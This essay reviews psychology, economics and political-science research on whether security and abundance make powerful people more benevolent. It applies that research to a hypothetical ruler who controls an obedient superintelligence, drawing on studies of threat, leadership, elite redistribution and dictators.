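
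A second line of research held that conservatives react more strongly to danger. In 2008, Oxley and colleagues showed 46 people in Nebraska frightening pictures, such as a spider on someone's face, and found that conservatives' skin responded more. Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues, in *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats*, showed the same pictures to 202 people in Philadelphia and found no difference. Two looser replications had also failed. Arceneaux et al. (2024), in *Being of one mind*, conclude that a stronger reaction to negative things is probably not what separates the right from the left.

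These failures weaken the idea that conservative views are partly a response to feeling unsafe, which was the explanation for why only conservatives' views shifted in the invulnerability experiment. They do not refute the experiment itself, because someone can want safety without sweating when shown a picture of a spider.

### Feeling cared for

The psychologists Mario Mikulincer and Phillip Shaver have studied a different kind of safety, the sense that someone would comfort you if you were in distress. In 2001 they reported that reminding people of supportive relationships made them less hostile to outsiders. In experiments published with two colleagues in 2005, people watched a woman go through increasingly unpleasant tasks and said whether they would take her place. Those who had just been reminded of someone they relied on felt more compassion and were more willing to take her place.

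Taking over an unpleasant task is much closer to benevolence than rating oneself as socially liberal. But these experiments, like the ones on death, rely on brief cues, so the same caution applies. Even if their findings hold, they may not support the optimist's case, because this kind of security comes from trusting that another person cares. Defeating every rival would not provide it, and a ruler on whom everyone depends might find it unusually hard to trust that anyone cares.

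### Leaders who could lose their position

Better support for Herd comes from experiments that varied how secure a person's power was. In Maner and Mead's *The essential tension between leadership and power* (2010), most leaders served their group's goals. The exceptions were leaders who strongly wanted dominance and whose position was at risk.

*Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes the experimental procedure. Some participants became leaders who directed a group task, evaluated the other members and decided what they would receive for taking part. The experimenters told some leaders that their position was fixed, and others that roles might change depending on how everyone performed. A third set of participants worked in groups of equals. Questionnaires measured how much each person wanted authority over others (dominance) and how much they wanted admiration (prestige).

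The experimenter then mentioned, as if in passing, that one group member was especially good at the task. The obvious way to help the group was to give that person an important job, but dominance-seeking leaders who could lose their position made the skilled member the timekeeper. In another experiment, such leaders preferred to send the skilled member away and keep an inept one. In a third, they held back most of the best clues from the group. Dominance-seeking leaders with a fixed position did none of this. Leaders who mainly wanted admiration helped the group whether or not their position was secure.

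Later experiments found similar behaviour. People who sought dominance and held an unstable position stopped a talented subordinate from exchanging messages with the others. They also placed their chairs about 5 inches from a skilled partner's, while equals placed theirs about 25 inches away. Those who felt more threatened sat closer to their partner.

These results fit Davidson's suggestion that bad people often do harm as a means to something else. Once their position was safe, the leaders had no reason to sabotage talented people, and they stopped. But this does not show that security made them care more about anyone. Maner and Case expected secure leaders to behave well because such leaders faced no obvious conflict between keeping their rank and helping the group. A fairer test of kindness would give secure leaders something to gain by hurting people.

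The leaders in unstable positions could lose their role to someone who did better, which is roughly how elections are supposed to work. Making leaders irreplaceable may take away their reason to suppress talented rivals, but it also prevents anyone from removing them for governing badly.

All the experiments that Maner and Case describe on this point come from Maner and his co-authors. The main finding also depends on a combination of personality and circumstance, which takes more participants to establish than a difference between two groups. *When those who know do share* (2019) found that having power did not make people share less information with their group. This result fits Maner and Mead's view that power alone does little harm, but the study did not test the effect of possibly losing power.

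### Powerful people who feel incompetent

A leader can also feel threatened without being at risk of removal. Fast and Chen (2009), in *When the Boss Feels Inadequate*, found in four studies that powerful people became aggressive when they felt incompetent in the area where they held power. The researchers measured power in real workplaces in two studies, had people recall a powerful role in one, and assigned people such a role in the laboratory in another. In two studies they also boosted some participants' sense of self-worth, and those participants' aggression disappeared.

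Like Maner and Mead's results, this suggests that insecurity causes much of the harm that people blame on power. An obedient superintelligence would remove threats to a ruler's position, but it might make the threat to the ruler's sense of competence permanent, because it would always be better at governing than the ruler.

The effect of boosting self-worth also complicates Herd's hope that the ruler will ask for the truth and become wiser by hearing it. If Fast and Chen are right, unflattering truths about how well the ruler governs could make the ruler more aggressive, while reassurance could calm the ruler. The ruler might then be gentler, at least in the short run, when advised by the yes-man AI that cousin_it fears, but might also learn less from it. A tactful adviser might be both honest and reassuring, but the ruler would have to want such an adviser.

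### Selfishness without any threat

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave leaders a reason to hurt their followers. Their first experiment had 478 Swiss business students, 162 of whom were randomly chosen as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about real money. The followers were in the same room but had no say in the decision and could not retaliate.

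By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A leader with one follower could give up 10 points to raise the follower's payment by 20, or gain 50 points by reducing it by 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and reduced the follower's payment by 180. Other leaders had three followers, who shared these losses equally. Followers together therefore lost more from each selfish choice than the leader gained. Bendahan and colleagues treated leaders with more followers or more options as having more power.

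*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) later used the same payments with other students and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows the share of leaders in each study who made a selfish choice. The first study's figures are estimates from its statistical model, and the second's are raw shares.

| Followers | Options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
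|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

Both kinds of power made leaders more selfish in the first study, but only the extra option did in the second. Even that result was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues added 14 leaders from sessions too small to be properly anonymous. The researchers suggest that leaders may behave better when they can tell whom they are hurting.

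It is also doubtful that the extra option changed anyone's character. More power gave leaders a bigger temptation, and some of them took it. Suppose that cheating a follower causes someone discomfort worth 100 points. That person will refuse to do it for 50 points and agree to do it for 150, with the same conscience in both cases. Giurge and colleagues' data fit this account: the middle selfish option attracted 25% of leaders when it was the worst available and 29% when it was not, while the new option attracted another 22%.

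The second study does offer one sign that having more followers changed how leaders thought. Before making their choices about money, leaders judged three moral dilemmas unrelated to the game, such as whether a doctor should give a suffering patient an overdose. Leaders with three followers gave less weight to principles of justice and the common good than leaders with one, by about half a standard deviation. This difference did not clearly carry over into their choices about money.

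The payments also happen to test whether people give more when the same sacrifice does more for others. A leader who gave up 10 points created 20 for each follower, so the total was 20 with one follower and 60 with three. In Giurge and colleagues' data, 34% of leaders with one follower made this sacrifice, compared with 44% of those with three. The optimist would expect an increase, but this one is small enough to be chance. A superintelligence would let a ruler give others far more for the same sacrifice than these leaders could.

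### Breaking one's own rule

In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked students what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% recommended the selfish option. The researchers told everyone the result and then made 168 of the students leaders, who each took 15 decisions. After the fifth decision, 72 of these leaders received two more followers, and after the tenth they received the larger selfish option as well.

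Most leaders broke the rule they had endorsed. Among those who had not recommended the selfish option, 47% of the leaders whose power stayed the same avoided it throughout the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power. The clearest increase in selfishness came after the larger option appeared, so temptation may again explain much of it. People who scored high on honesty in a personality test behaved better at first, but gaining power made them more selfish at about the same rate as everyone else.

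Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's choice with a formula. In a simplified form, the leader's satisfaction is

L + l·x − k·(x − n)

where L is what the leader has to begin with, x is how much the leader takes, l is the gain from taking one more unit, n is the most that other people consider fair, and k is the discomfort of going one unit beyond that. The last term applies only when x is greater than n. A leader will go beyond what is fair if l is greater than k. The researchers think that power lowers k, because powerful people are less aware of how their decisions affect others.

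These experiments show that safety alone does not make people fair while they still want something that others have. They do not show that a post-scarcity ruler would rob anyone, because the l for money would be close to zero for a ruler who has everything, so even a weak conscience might prevent theft. But if the ruler enjoys obedience or humiliating people, the l for those things need not fall, and on this theory the k would still shrink.

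The experiments differ in what they leave the powerful person to fear and to want:

| Situation | Power over others | Threat to position | Reason to harm others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined invulnerability | None | None | None |
| Fixed leadership (Maner and Mead) | Some | None | Little |
| Unstable leadership (Maner and Mead) | Some | Yes | Keeping the position |
| Payment game (Bendahan and colleagues) | Full control of payments | None | Money |
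| Post-scarcity ruler | Nearly total | None | Status, ideology or enjoyment |

None of the experiments reproduces the last row. The closest is fixed leadership, where leaders behaved well but had no opportunity to act on a grudge or impose a creed.

### Whether power changes people or reveals them

Many other experiments try to make people feel powerful briefly, often by asking them to remember a time when they had power. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found no significant overall effect on helpful or generous behaviour, though the effect depended on whether other people could see the behaviour. Similarly, *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 140 people, found that arousing a desire for power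 could increase giving, depending on whether the experimenter was present.

An average near zero could mean that power does nothing, or that it pushes people in opposite directions. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) describes a review, led by Tyler Sabey, of more than 400 studies, which found that power strengthens people's emotions and existing traits. In work described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Lamprinakos and colleagues (2024) found that feeling powerful made people cheat more or less, depending on what they had been thinking about cheating beforehand.

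If this is right, the average is a poor guide to how a single ruler will behave. Suppose half of all people would normally give away 60% of a windfall and the other half 40%, and power moves the first group to 80% and the second to 20%. The average stays at 50%, but who is in charge now matters much more. Herd could accept this, since he thinks most people wish others more good than ill. Bendahan and colleagues' results are less favourable, because in their experiment honest people did not become more honest with power.

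Asking powerful people about their intentions may reveal little about their motives. In three studies, *Power shapes power construal* (2024) found that people who felt powerful tended to see power as a way to serve others, and that a sense of entitlement accounted for this view. A ruler could sincerely believe he ruled for his subjects' benefit while mainly feeling that he deserved to rule.

### From minutes to decades

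These experiments assign feelings of safety or power at random, so they can separate the effect of a situation from the kind of person who ends up in it. That separation is also a limitation when applying the results to a real ruler, because nobody would assign control of a superintelligence at random. Bendahan and colleagues point out that corrupt people may be the ones who seek power. Maner and Mead's dominance-seekers are probably a better model of such a ruler than the average student.

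These effects might weaken or strengthen over time. Someone who imagines becoming invulnerable notices the change from a minute earlier, but a ruler who has been perfectly safe for thirty years might feel nothing in particular about it. Napier and colleagues expect the change in attitudes to last only as long as the feeling of safety does. Selfish habits, however, might grow with practice. In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, leaders whose power stayed the same did not become more selfish over 15 decisions, but they made all of them in one session.

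It is also unclear how powerful the participants felt. According to *Redefining power in social psychology*, an editorial from December 2025, researchers had lacked a validated measure of what their experiments try to create, the experience of gaining or losing power. Even a leader with a "fixed" position knew that the session would soon end and that the experimenter had set the rules.

The most hopeful result, that secure dominance-seekers treated talented subordinates well, has a more basic limit. Those leaders gave the skilled person an important job because the group needed the skill. A superintelligence would free a ruler from the fear of rivals, but also from the need for anyone's skill, which was these leaders' reason for treating a subordinate well.

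## The attitudes and giving of wealthy elites

Rich people in stable democracies have more lasting material security than any laboratory experiment has given its participants. Many have had more money than they need for decades, and they seldom have to fear hunger, eviction or violence. But their wealth was not assigned at random, so they may differ from other people in ways that their wealth did not cause. This partly helps in predicting how a ruler would behave, because someone who gains control of a superintelligence will probably come from a similar group.

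### Tolerant entrepreneurs who dislike regulation

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include the head of an AI company among the people who might seize power, so the views of technology entrepreneurs are especially relevant. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed founders and chief executives from a technology industry database in February 2017. They received 691 responses, from 16% of the people they approached, and analysed those from US citizens and residents. Most respondents were millionaires.

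These entrepreneurs held the tolerant views one would expect from values surveys: 96% supported same-sex marriage, 79% considered abortion a matter of personal choice, and 56% wanted more immigration. They also supported redistribution, with 83% in favour of higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year and 82% in favour of universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. Only 23.5% said they would like a society where government provides defence and police and otherwise leaves people alone to earn what they can, compared with 43.8% of ordinary Democrats. The statement about limited government comes from *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (Page, Bartels and Seawright, 2013), which surveyed rich people around Chicago because the wealthy have more political influence than other citizens.

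The entrepreneurs were much more conservative about regulation. 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of ordinary Democrats. So they were generous with their money but disliked limits on how they ran their companies. Many of them sincerely believe that free markets serve people well, so this does not make them would-be tyrants. But benevolence, as used here, includes restraining one's own power, and their answers are less reassuring about that than about sharing wealth.

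Wealth does not seem to explain the technology entrepreneurs' tolerance. Millionaires in a survey of the general public were less liberal than the entrepreneurs on social issues, redistribution and globalization, although the survey included only about 70 millionaires. Broockman and colleagues also surveyed undergraduates at Stanford, the university that produces the most founders of technology companies. Computer science students held many of the founders' views before they had made any money, while biology students did not. The industry probably attracts people with these views, so the survey of entrepreneurs, which is nearly ten years old, is better evidence about who becomes rich in technology than about how security changes people.

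### How the rich divide other people's money

Other wealthy Americans are less keen on redistribution. *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?* (Cohn, Jessen and colleagues, 2019) compared 465 people in the top 5% by income or financial assets with 417 from the rest of the population. Each participant was shown two online workers who had done the same task. One worker started with $6 and the other with nothing, and the participant could move any amount from the first to the second. The table shows the average share moved, where 50% would give both workers the same amount.

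| How the first worker had won the $6 | Top 5% | Other Americans |
|---|---|---|
| By chance | 36.5% | 42.6% |
| By performance, with some risk of bad luck | 27.4% | 32.9% |
| By performance | 23.8% | 26.3% |

The gap was widest when chance decided the winner, and was not statistically significant when performance did. Among the rich, 25% moved nothing to a worker who had been unlucky, compared with 12% of other Americans. The participants' own money was not at stake, so greed cannot explain this. Those who moved nothing seem to have thought it fair for luck to leave one person with everything. A ruler who owed an enormous fortune partly to luck might feel as little obligation to share it.

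The published version of the study, *Wealthy Americans and redistribution* (Cohn, Jessen and colleagues, 2023), reports that people who had become rich were especially accepting of inequality. They resemble Inglehart's miser, who kept the habits of a poor childhood after he became wealthy. But people born rich held views similar to the general population's, so the study offers little evidence that growing up with plenty makes people want to share.

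Students on their way into the elite made similar choices. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of task to 271 business students at Cornell University. They measured inequality from 0, an equal split, to 1, where one worker gets everything. When luck decided the winner, the students left an average inequality of 0.43, equivalent to splitting the $6 into about $4.29 and $1.71, compared with 0.36 for a representative sample of Americans. The difference is about a quarter to a third of the gap between Americans and Scandinavians.

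The business students were also unusually sensitive to waste. In one version, each dollar they took from the winner gave the loser only 50 cents. This raised the inequality they left by 0.20, whereas such a cost hardly changes what the average American does.

### Sharing one's own money

To test how elites share money, Fisman and colleagues had 208 Yale law students and 309 other Americans aged 40 or younger divide money between themselves and an anonymous person, according to The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015). The researchers varied how much a participant had to give up for the other person to gain a dollar. They called participants efficiency-focused if they spent a smaller share of their money on the other person when giving became more expensive, and equality-focused if they spent a larger share.

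Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans* reports that 79.8% of the law students were efficiency-focused, compared with 49.8% of the other Americans. The law students were also more likely to be selfish, even though more than ten times as many of them identified as Democrats as Republicans. Daniel Markovits, one of the researchers, called it "an eliteness effect".

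That description fits efficiency better than selfishness. The study also included a group that Slate (2015) describes as an intermediate elite, made up of Berkeley undergraduates and people with both postgraduate degrees and household incomes above $100,000. They came between the other two groups on efficiency but were more selfish than the Yale students, so selfishness did not rise steadily with status. Preuss and colleagues cite work by Nax and others suggesting that procedural differences may explain the gap between the elite and everyone else.

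Together, these studies suggest that liberal views only weakly predict willingness to share. Technology entrepreneurs supported both tolerance and redistribution, while law students, most of them Democrats, kept more for themselves than other Americans did. This makes it harder to treat rising tolerance in values surveys as evidence of rising benevolence.

### Whether richer people behave worse

In 2012, Piff and colleagues published seven studies suggesting that people of higher social class behave less ethically. According to *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*, these people were more likely to break the law while driving, take valued goods, lie in negotiations and cheat to win. In the last study, the class difference disappeared when the researchers first prompted people to think about the benefits of greed.

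The theory behind such findings is almost the reverse of Inglehart's. As *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* explains it, poorer people face more threats and have to rely on others to achieve their aims, so they pay more attention to other people and become more helpful. Security would then weaken concern for others by making people need each other less. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would be the extreme case, since such a ruler would need nobody.

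Larger tests have mostly contradicted Piff and colleagues. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* reports no evidence that higher-class people were more willing to deceive someone in an imaginary negotiation. In most samples, they were less willing. The paper also reports little evidence of a class difference in compassion.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, tested actual behavior. They delivered envelopes addressed to someone else to randomly chosen households in expensive and cheap homes, to see who would return them. The richer households were no less likely to return them. This is a particularly good test because the residents did not know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to impress the researchers.

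Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy had millionaires divide €100 between themselves and a partner who was either rich or poor. Cohn and colleagues list this among several studies of rich people, rather than students, that did not find the rich more selfish.

The most comprehensive evidence comes from *Social class and prosociality* (2025), which combines 471 studies of more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies. Higher-class people were slightly more helpful and generous, with a correlation of 0.065. At that correlation, a random person from the higher-class half of a population would be more generous than a random person from the lower-class half about 54% of the time. NDTV's *Can Money Buy Morality?* (2025) describes a similarly modest link with income in a study of over 80,000 people in 76 countries.

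Wealth does not seem to make people callous, but money itself may not be what makes better-off people more helpful. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* describes an experiment with lost and misdelivered letters in which people in better-off suburbs helped more often. Helping was linked to residents' education and occupations, but not consistently to their economic resources.

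The link between class and generosity may also depend on whether the generosity is public. In the combined studies, the correlation was 0.065 in public but only 0.016, close to zero, in private. Wu (2025), the first author of the research, suggests in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* that higher-class people may care a bit more about the reputation they gain from public generosity. Only a few studies tested this, and the replications in four countries found no difference between public and private generosity.

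Rich people have reason to worry about their reputations. *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* reports a survey of 2,110 Americans, who judged the same misconduct more harshly when a high-status person committed it. A post-scarcity ruler would be the most visible person alive, but could ignore criticism or forbid it. If reputation accounts for the extra generosity of the rich, a ruler would share that generosity only if they still wanted to be admired.

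### What the rich give away

Cohn and colleagues found that the top 5% of Americans accepted more inequality than everyone else and also reported giving more to charity. They said they had donated 6.5% of their income in the previous year, compared with 4.3% for everyone else. Both groups may have exaggerated, but the result suggests that people can be generous without thinking that others have any claim on their money.

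The top 5% gave more voluntarily, but they also wanted lower taxes on high incomes and large estates. Distrust of how the government would spend the money does not seem to explain this, because the two groups trusted the government equally little. Rich donors may like to decide who benefits, but the researchers did not test this. All of a post-scarcity ruler's giving would be voluntary, and the ruler would decide who received it.

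Rich people can donate a respectable share of their income and still give away very little of their wealth. Someone who owns $10 million, earns 4% a year on it and donates 6.5% of those earnings gives $26,000, or 0.26% of the fortune, which will keep growing if the owner lives modestly. Some very rich people intend to give much more later. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge promise most of their wealth to charity during their lifetimes or in their wills. They can therefore give little for decades without breaking their word, and a ruler who expected never to die could put off giving forever.

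### One percent of an enormous economy

Herd accepts that a ruler might keep most of the wealth and leave scraps for everyone else. But he expects the economy to keep growing exponentially, and he thinks even 1% of it would eventually give people a better material life than anyone has had before.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the ruler's satisfaction is

(1 − α)·ln c + α·ln w

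where c is what the ruler consumes, w is what everyone else receives, and α is the weight the ruler puts on others. The ruler has total wealth W, and each unit that others receive costs p. To be as satisfied as possible, the ruler spends until an extra unit of wealth would add the same satisfaction either way:

(1 − α)/c = α/(p·w)

Since c + p·w must equal W, the ruler spends a share α of W on other people, however rich the ruler becomes.

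Suppose α is 0.001, so that the ruler cares 999 times as much about personal consumption as about everyone else's. In an economy the size of today's, the ruler would spend 0.1% of output on other people, and most of them would starve if they had no other income. If the economy grew a thousandfold and the ruler became no kinder, the same 0.1% would equal all of today's output. Divided equally among today's population, it would give everyone today's average income. If α were 0.01, the economy would only need to grow a hundredfold.

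The model assumes that the richer other people get, the less the ruler values giving them another unit. If the ruler valued every unit they received equally, the ruler would keep a fixed amount and give away the rest. The donations of rich Americans look much more like a constant share of income. The top 5% gave a somewhat larger fraction of their income than other people did, but far less than everything above a comfortable living.

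A superintelligence might also make helping people cheaper, and here the elite's concern for efficiency could benefit the ruler's subjects. In the model above, a lower price does not change the share given, though each unit of spending helps more. A more general version lets the share respond to the price:

share given / share kept = (α/(1 − α))^σ × p^(1 − σ)

σ is above 1 for an efficiency-focused person and below 1 for an equality-focused person. When σ is exactly 1, the model is the same as the earlier one. The table shows what each person would give with an α of 0.01, before and after the cost of helping falls to a thousandth of its original level.

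| Type of ruler | Share given at full cost | Share given at a thousandth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency-focused (σ = 2) | 0.01% | 9.3% |
| In between (σ = 1) | 1% | 1% |
| Equality-focused (σ = 0.5) | 9.1% | 0.3% |

When giving is at full cost, the efficiency-focused ruler gives by far the least of the three, but after the cost falls, that ruler gives the most. Even the equality-focused ruler's subjects receive about 35 times as much as before, because the ruler gives a smaller share but it buys far more. The law and business students who seemed less willing to share may therefore be better candidates than they looked. But the experiments varied the cost of giving only modestly, so nobody knows whether people would respond the same way to a thousandfold fall.

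### Motives that cancel a small weight

The argument fails if α is zero, because a zero share of any fortune is nothing. If α is negative, growth gives the ruler more to spend on cruelty. A low cost to the giver is not always enough to make people share. In the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, a quarter of the rich participants left an unlucky worker with no share of the $6, although sharing would have cost them nothing. They may have been reluctant to take money from the other worker, a problem that a ruler with abundant resources would not face.

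A taste for rank can also cancel a small amount of goodwill. Suppose the ruler enjoys being richer than everyone else, and this adds r·ln(c/w) to their satisfaction. Collecting the terms gives

(1 − α + r)·ln c + (α − r)·ln w

so the share given falls from α to α − r. With an α of 0.01 and an r of 0.004, the ruler gives 0.6%, and enough growth could still make everyone comfortable. If r is 0.01 or more, the ruler gives nothing. Further growth does not help, because this ruler cares about the ratio between their wealth and other people's, which growth leaves unchanged.

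The main weakness of the one-percent argument is that, although it requires appealingly little goodwill, an equally small opposing motive is enough to defeat it. Many people probably give strangers' welfare a weight of at least 0.001, and many probably give their own rank at least that much. The outcome depends on which weight is larger, and none of these studies measured both in the same person.

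*Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high* found the relationship in its title, which is some evidence that large inequalities do not discourage generosity. If the rich cared more about rank than goodwill, we might expect them to give less in order to protect a large lead. But local income gaps are tiny compared with the gap between a post-scarcity ruler and everyone else, and a donation today rarely threatens the donor's position.

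A wish to control how other people live is harder to put into the formula, because it changes what w means. The ruler values other people's welfare as the ruler understands it. A religious ruler might spend a generous share on everyone but require worship in return, and consider this the best use of the money. The subjects could be rich but unable to live as they chose. Growth would make the problem worse if it gave the ruler better ways to enforce the conditions.

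The formula also leaves out who receives the money. A ruler could spend the whole share on relatives, followers or the new creatures that cousin_it imagines.

### Why cheap hardship persists

cousin_it objects that people already fail to prevent suffering that would cost them little to prevent. If people were good enough by nature, he argues, there would not be so much easily preventable homelessness. He thinks history puts an upper limit on how good people are, and that the limit is quite low.

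In the same online comment, cousin_it argued that competition prevents post-scarcity, because rivals can use up any amount of resources fighting one another and whoever refuses gets taken over. Herd replied that he would agree with cousin_it about leaders if his own view did not include post-scarcity. But he expects any intense competition to be brief, and thinks that 1% of the growing total would be enough even if the competition lasted.

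cousin_it's point about competition matters less for a single ruler without rivals. He allowed that one powerful and benevolent agent might create post-scarcity by giving handouts to everyone else, though this assumes the benevolence that is in question.

His point about homelessness is harder to dismiss, but it does not show that rich people put no weight on others. Someone with $10 billion and an α of 0.001 would spend $10 million on other people, and might spend it all on a museum or a university. Rich people can also tell themselves that the government or another donor will deal with homelessness. A ruler who owned everything could not use that excuse, and could have a superintelligence solve the practical problems that make homelessness hard to end even with plenty of money.

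Still, a larger fortune would not change whom the ruler sympathizes with. Donors who overlook homeless people today could afford to help them, so cost cannot be the whole explanation. Telling a superintelligence to help everyone, as Herd imagines, would take almost no effort, but the ruler would have to care about people whom the rich now find easy to ignore.

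## How rulers behave when their hold on power is safe

Wealthy donors can ignore homeless people but cannot legally jail them or seize their land. Many rulers could do both, so their conduct more directly tests whether safety makes powerful people kinder.

If rulers are cruel mainly because they fear losing power, those who are harder to overthrow should repress their people less. Davidson's hope that bad people would behave better once their power was secure relies on this prediction. But if rulers treat people well mainly because they need them, those who depend on fewer people should treat the rest worse, which is closer to cousin_it's pessimism. Herd accepts some of each view, blaming competition for most cruelty but also writing that rulers have historically treated subjects according to how much they needed their loyalty.

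The predictions are hard to test separately because most things that make a ruler safer, such as a loyal secret police, also make the ruler less dependent.

### The bandit who stays

The best-known argument that a secure ruler is good for subjects comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). In 1920s China, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he fought. Olson's explanation is that a roving bandit takes everything and leaves, so nobody has a reason to produce much. A "stationary bandit" who robs the same people every year gets more by taking only part of what they produce and stopping anyone else from robbing or killing them.

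Such a ruler will even pay for public goods like peace and order, which benefit everyone. If he collects a third of the national income in tax, he receives a third of any increase. He therefore keeps spending on public goods until an extra dollar raises national income by only three dollars, which brings him back just the dollar he spent.

A ruler's treatment of his subjects also depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose he can seize a farm worth $100 or leave it alone and collect $10 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, seizing it brings him $50 more than taxing it if he expects to fall in five years, but $200 less if he expects to last thirty. Olson thinks this gives subjects good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king".

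Olson agrees with the optimist that security improves a ruler's conduct, but he attributes the improvement to self-interest rather than kindness. His secure ruler still sets taxes at whatever rate brings in the most money. Olson compares him to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have water and protection. If a superintelligence produced everything the ruler wanted, his subjects' work would add nothing to his income, and even an endless reign would give him no financial reason to look after them.

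Olson also doubts that rulers run out of things to want. He writes that the main costs of autocrats come from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, much more than from luxuries such as palaces and shoes. Material abundance would not obviously satisfy those appetites.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that the stationary bandit theory treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximizer, which Stalin and Mao were not. Both held power for decades and had a financial reason to keep their subjects alive and productive, but millions died under their policies. Ideology or suspicion can evidently outweigh a ruler's financial interest in his subjects, and a post-scarcity ruler would not even have that interest.

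### How many supporters a ruler needs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues explain rulers' conduct by how many people's support a ruler needs. In their selectorate theory, the "selectorate" is everyone with some chance of joining the ruler's supporters. This includes any citizen where all adults can vote, even if the elections are rigged, but only a small part of the population in most monarchies and military juntas (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues 2001). The "winning coalition" is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs.

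A small example shows why the size of the coalition matters. Suppose the ruler of a country of a million people has $10 million to spend. He could spend it all on a public health programme worth $50 to each citizen, or divide it among the supporters he needs.

| Supporters needed | Handout for each | Value of the programme to each | What supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $20 | $50 | The programme |
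| 200,000 | $50 | $50 | Either |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $50 | Handouts |
| 0 | – | – | The ruler has nobody to please |

The programme costs $10 million and creates $50 million of benefits, but a ruler who depends on a thousand people would risk his position by choosing it.

Those thousand supporters are also easy to keep. If a rival took over and chose supporters at random from a selectorate of a million, each current supporter would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen. So they will stay loyal for much less than $10 million, and the ruler can spend the rest as he likes. In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, Bueno de Mesquita (2007) uses this to explain why autocrats can govern badly for a long time while democratic leaders who govern well often lose office.

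He also says that autocrats are more likely than democratic leaders to lose power in their first year or two, which gives them a reason to behave somewhat like democrats. Those who survive become considerably safer than democratic leaders and are "liberated" to act as they wish. This is close to Herd's idea that safety frees a ruler from pressure, but Bueno de Mesquita expects most autocrats to use the freedom badly.

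A post-scarcity ruler belongs in the last row of the table. The theory makes no prediction about what this ruler's subjects receive, because all spending is at the ruler's discretion. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping as autocrats who used their discretion for the public good, but he thinks such people are rare. He adds that Mao and Castro seem to have wanted to help the poor but had bad ideas about how to do it. Herd emphasizes cases like Mao's. He estimates that famines caused by mismanagement killed about ten times as many people as malice did, and a superintelligence would prevent such mistakes. If they are right about Mao, better advice would have saved many of his subjects even if his character had stayed the same. It would have helped less in Zaire, where Bueno de Mesquita thinks Mobutu Sese Seko simply looted the state.

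### Repression in answer to threats

The optimist's best evidence comes from research on when governments use force against their own people. Davenport's *State Repression and Political Order* (2007) reviewed about forty years of statistical studies of repression, which includes spying, bans, arrests, torture and mass killing. The most stable finding was that governments repress more when people challenge them. Davenport calls this the "law of coercive responsiveness", and *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment* (2023) still describes it as one of the most consistent results in the field. Leaders also turn to violence more often when they are likely to lose office, which is more direct evidence for the claim that fear drives cruelty.

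The law gives the direction of the effect more than its size, because researchers measure repression in different ways. Some count arrests and executions, while others rate how severe a country's repression was over a whole year. The records are also uneven. Newspapers tend to miss small or drawn-out events, and human rights organisations document what governments do but say little about what dissidents did beforehand.

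The law does not imply that a ruler without challengers would leave people alone, because repression may be the reason nobody protests. *Licensing Repression* (Davenport 2015) describes governments that identify threats before any dissent takes place, as the United States did in its campaign against communists from the 1930s to the 1960s. According to *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships*, nearly 60% of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent protest campaign, but those regimes probably still relied on police.

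Repression also tends to outlast its causes. Davenport and Appel studied periods of repression between 1976 and 2006 in *The Death and Life of State Repression* (2022). They describe repression as a slow-moving process that adapts poorly to circumstances and seldom changes unless something disturbs the ruling group. A ruler who used terror to take power might keep using it out of habit after the danger had passed. This worry is weaker for a ruler with an obedient superintelligence, who could end the terror with one order and would have no secret police with jobs to protect. But the ruler would have to want to give that order, and nobody could disturb the ruling group.

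Democracies are a problem for the idea that job security makes leaders gentle. Davenport's *The Promise of Democratic Pacification* examined 137 countries from 1976 to 1996 and found that democracy generally reduced both killing and political restrictions. Elected leaders lose office more easily than established autocrats, so their dependence on voters explains this finding better than safety does.

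Herd could reply that elected leaders are safer in the sense that matters, because losing office does them so little harm. Suppose a prime minister has a 25% chance of losing office each year and a dictator has a 3% chance. The prime minister would retire, but the dictator and his family might die in prison. If the dictator considers that outcome a hundred times as bad as retirement, his expected annual loss is twelve times the prime minister's (3% × 100 = 3, against 25% × 1 = 0.25), even though he is much harder to remove.

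This is a good reply, and it makes all the evidence about secure dictators harder to interpret. Political scientists can estimate a ruler's chance of losing power, but they rarely know how much he fears it.

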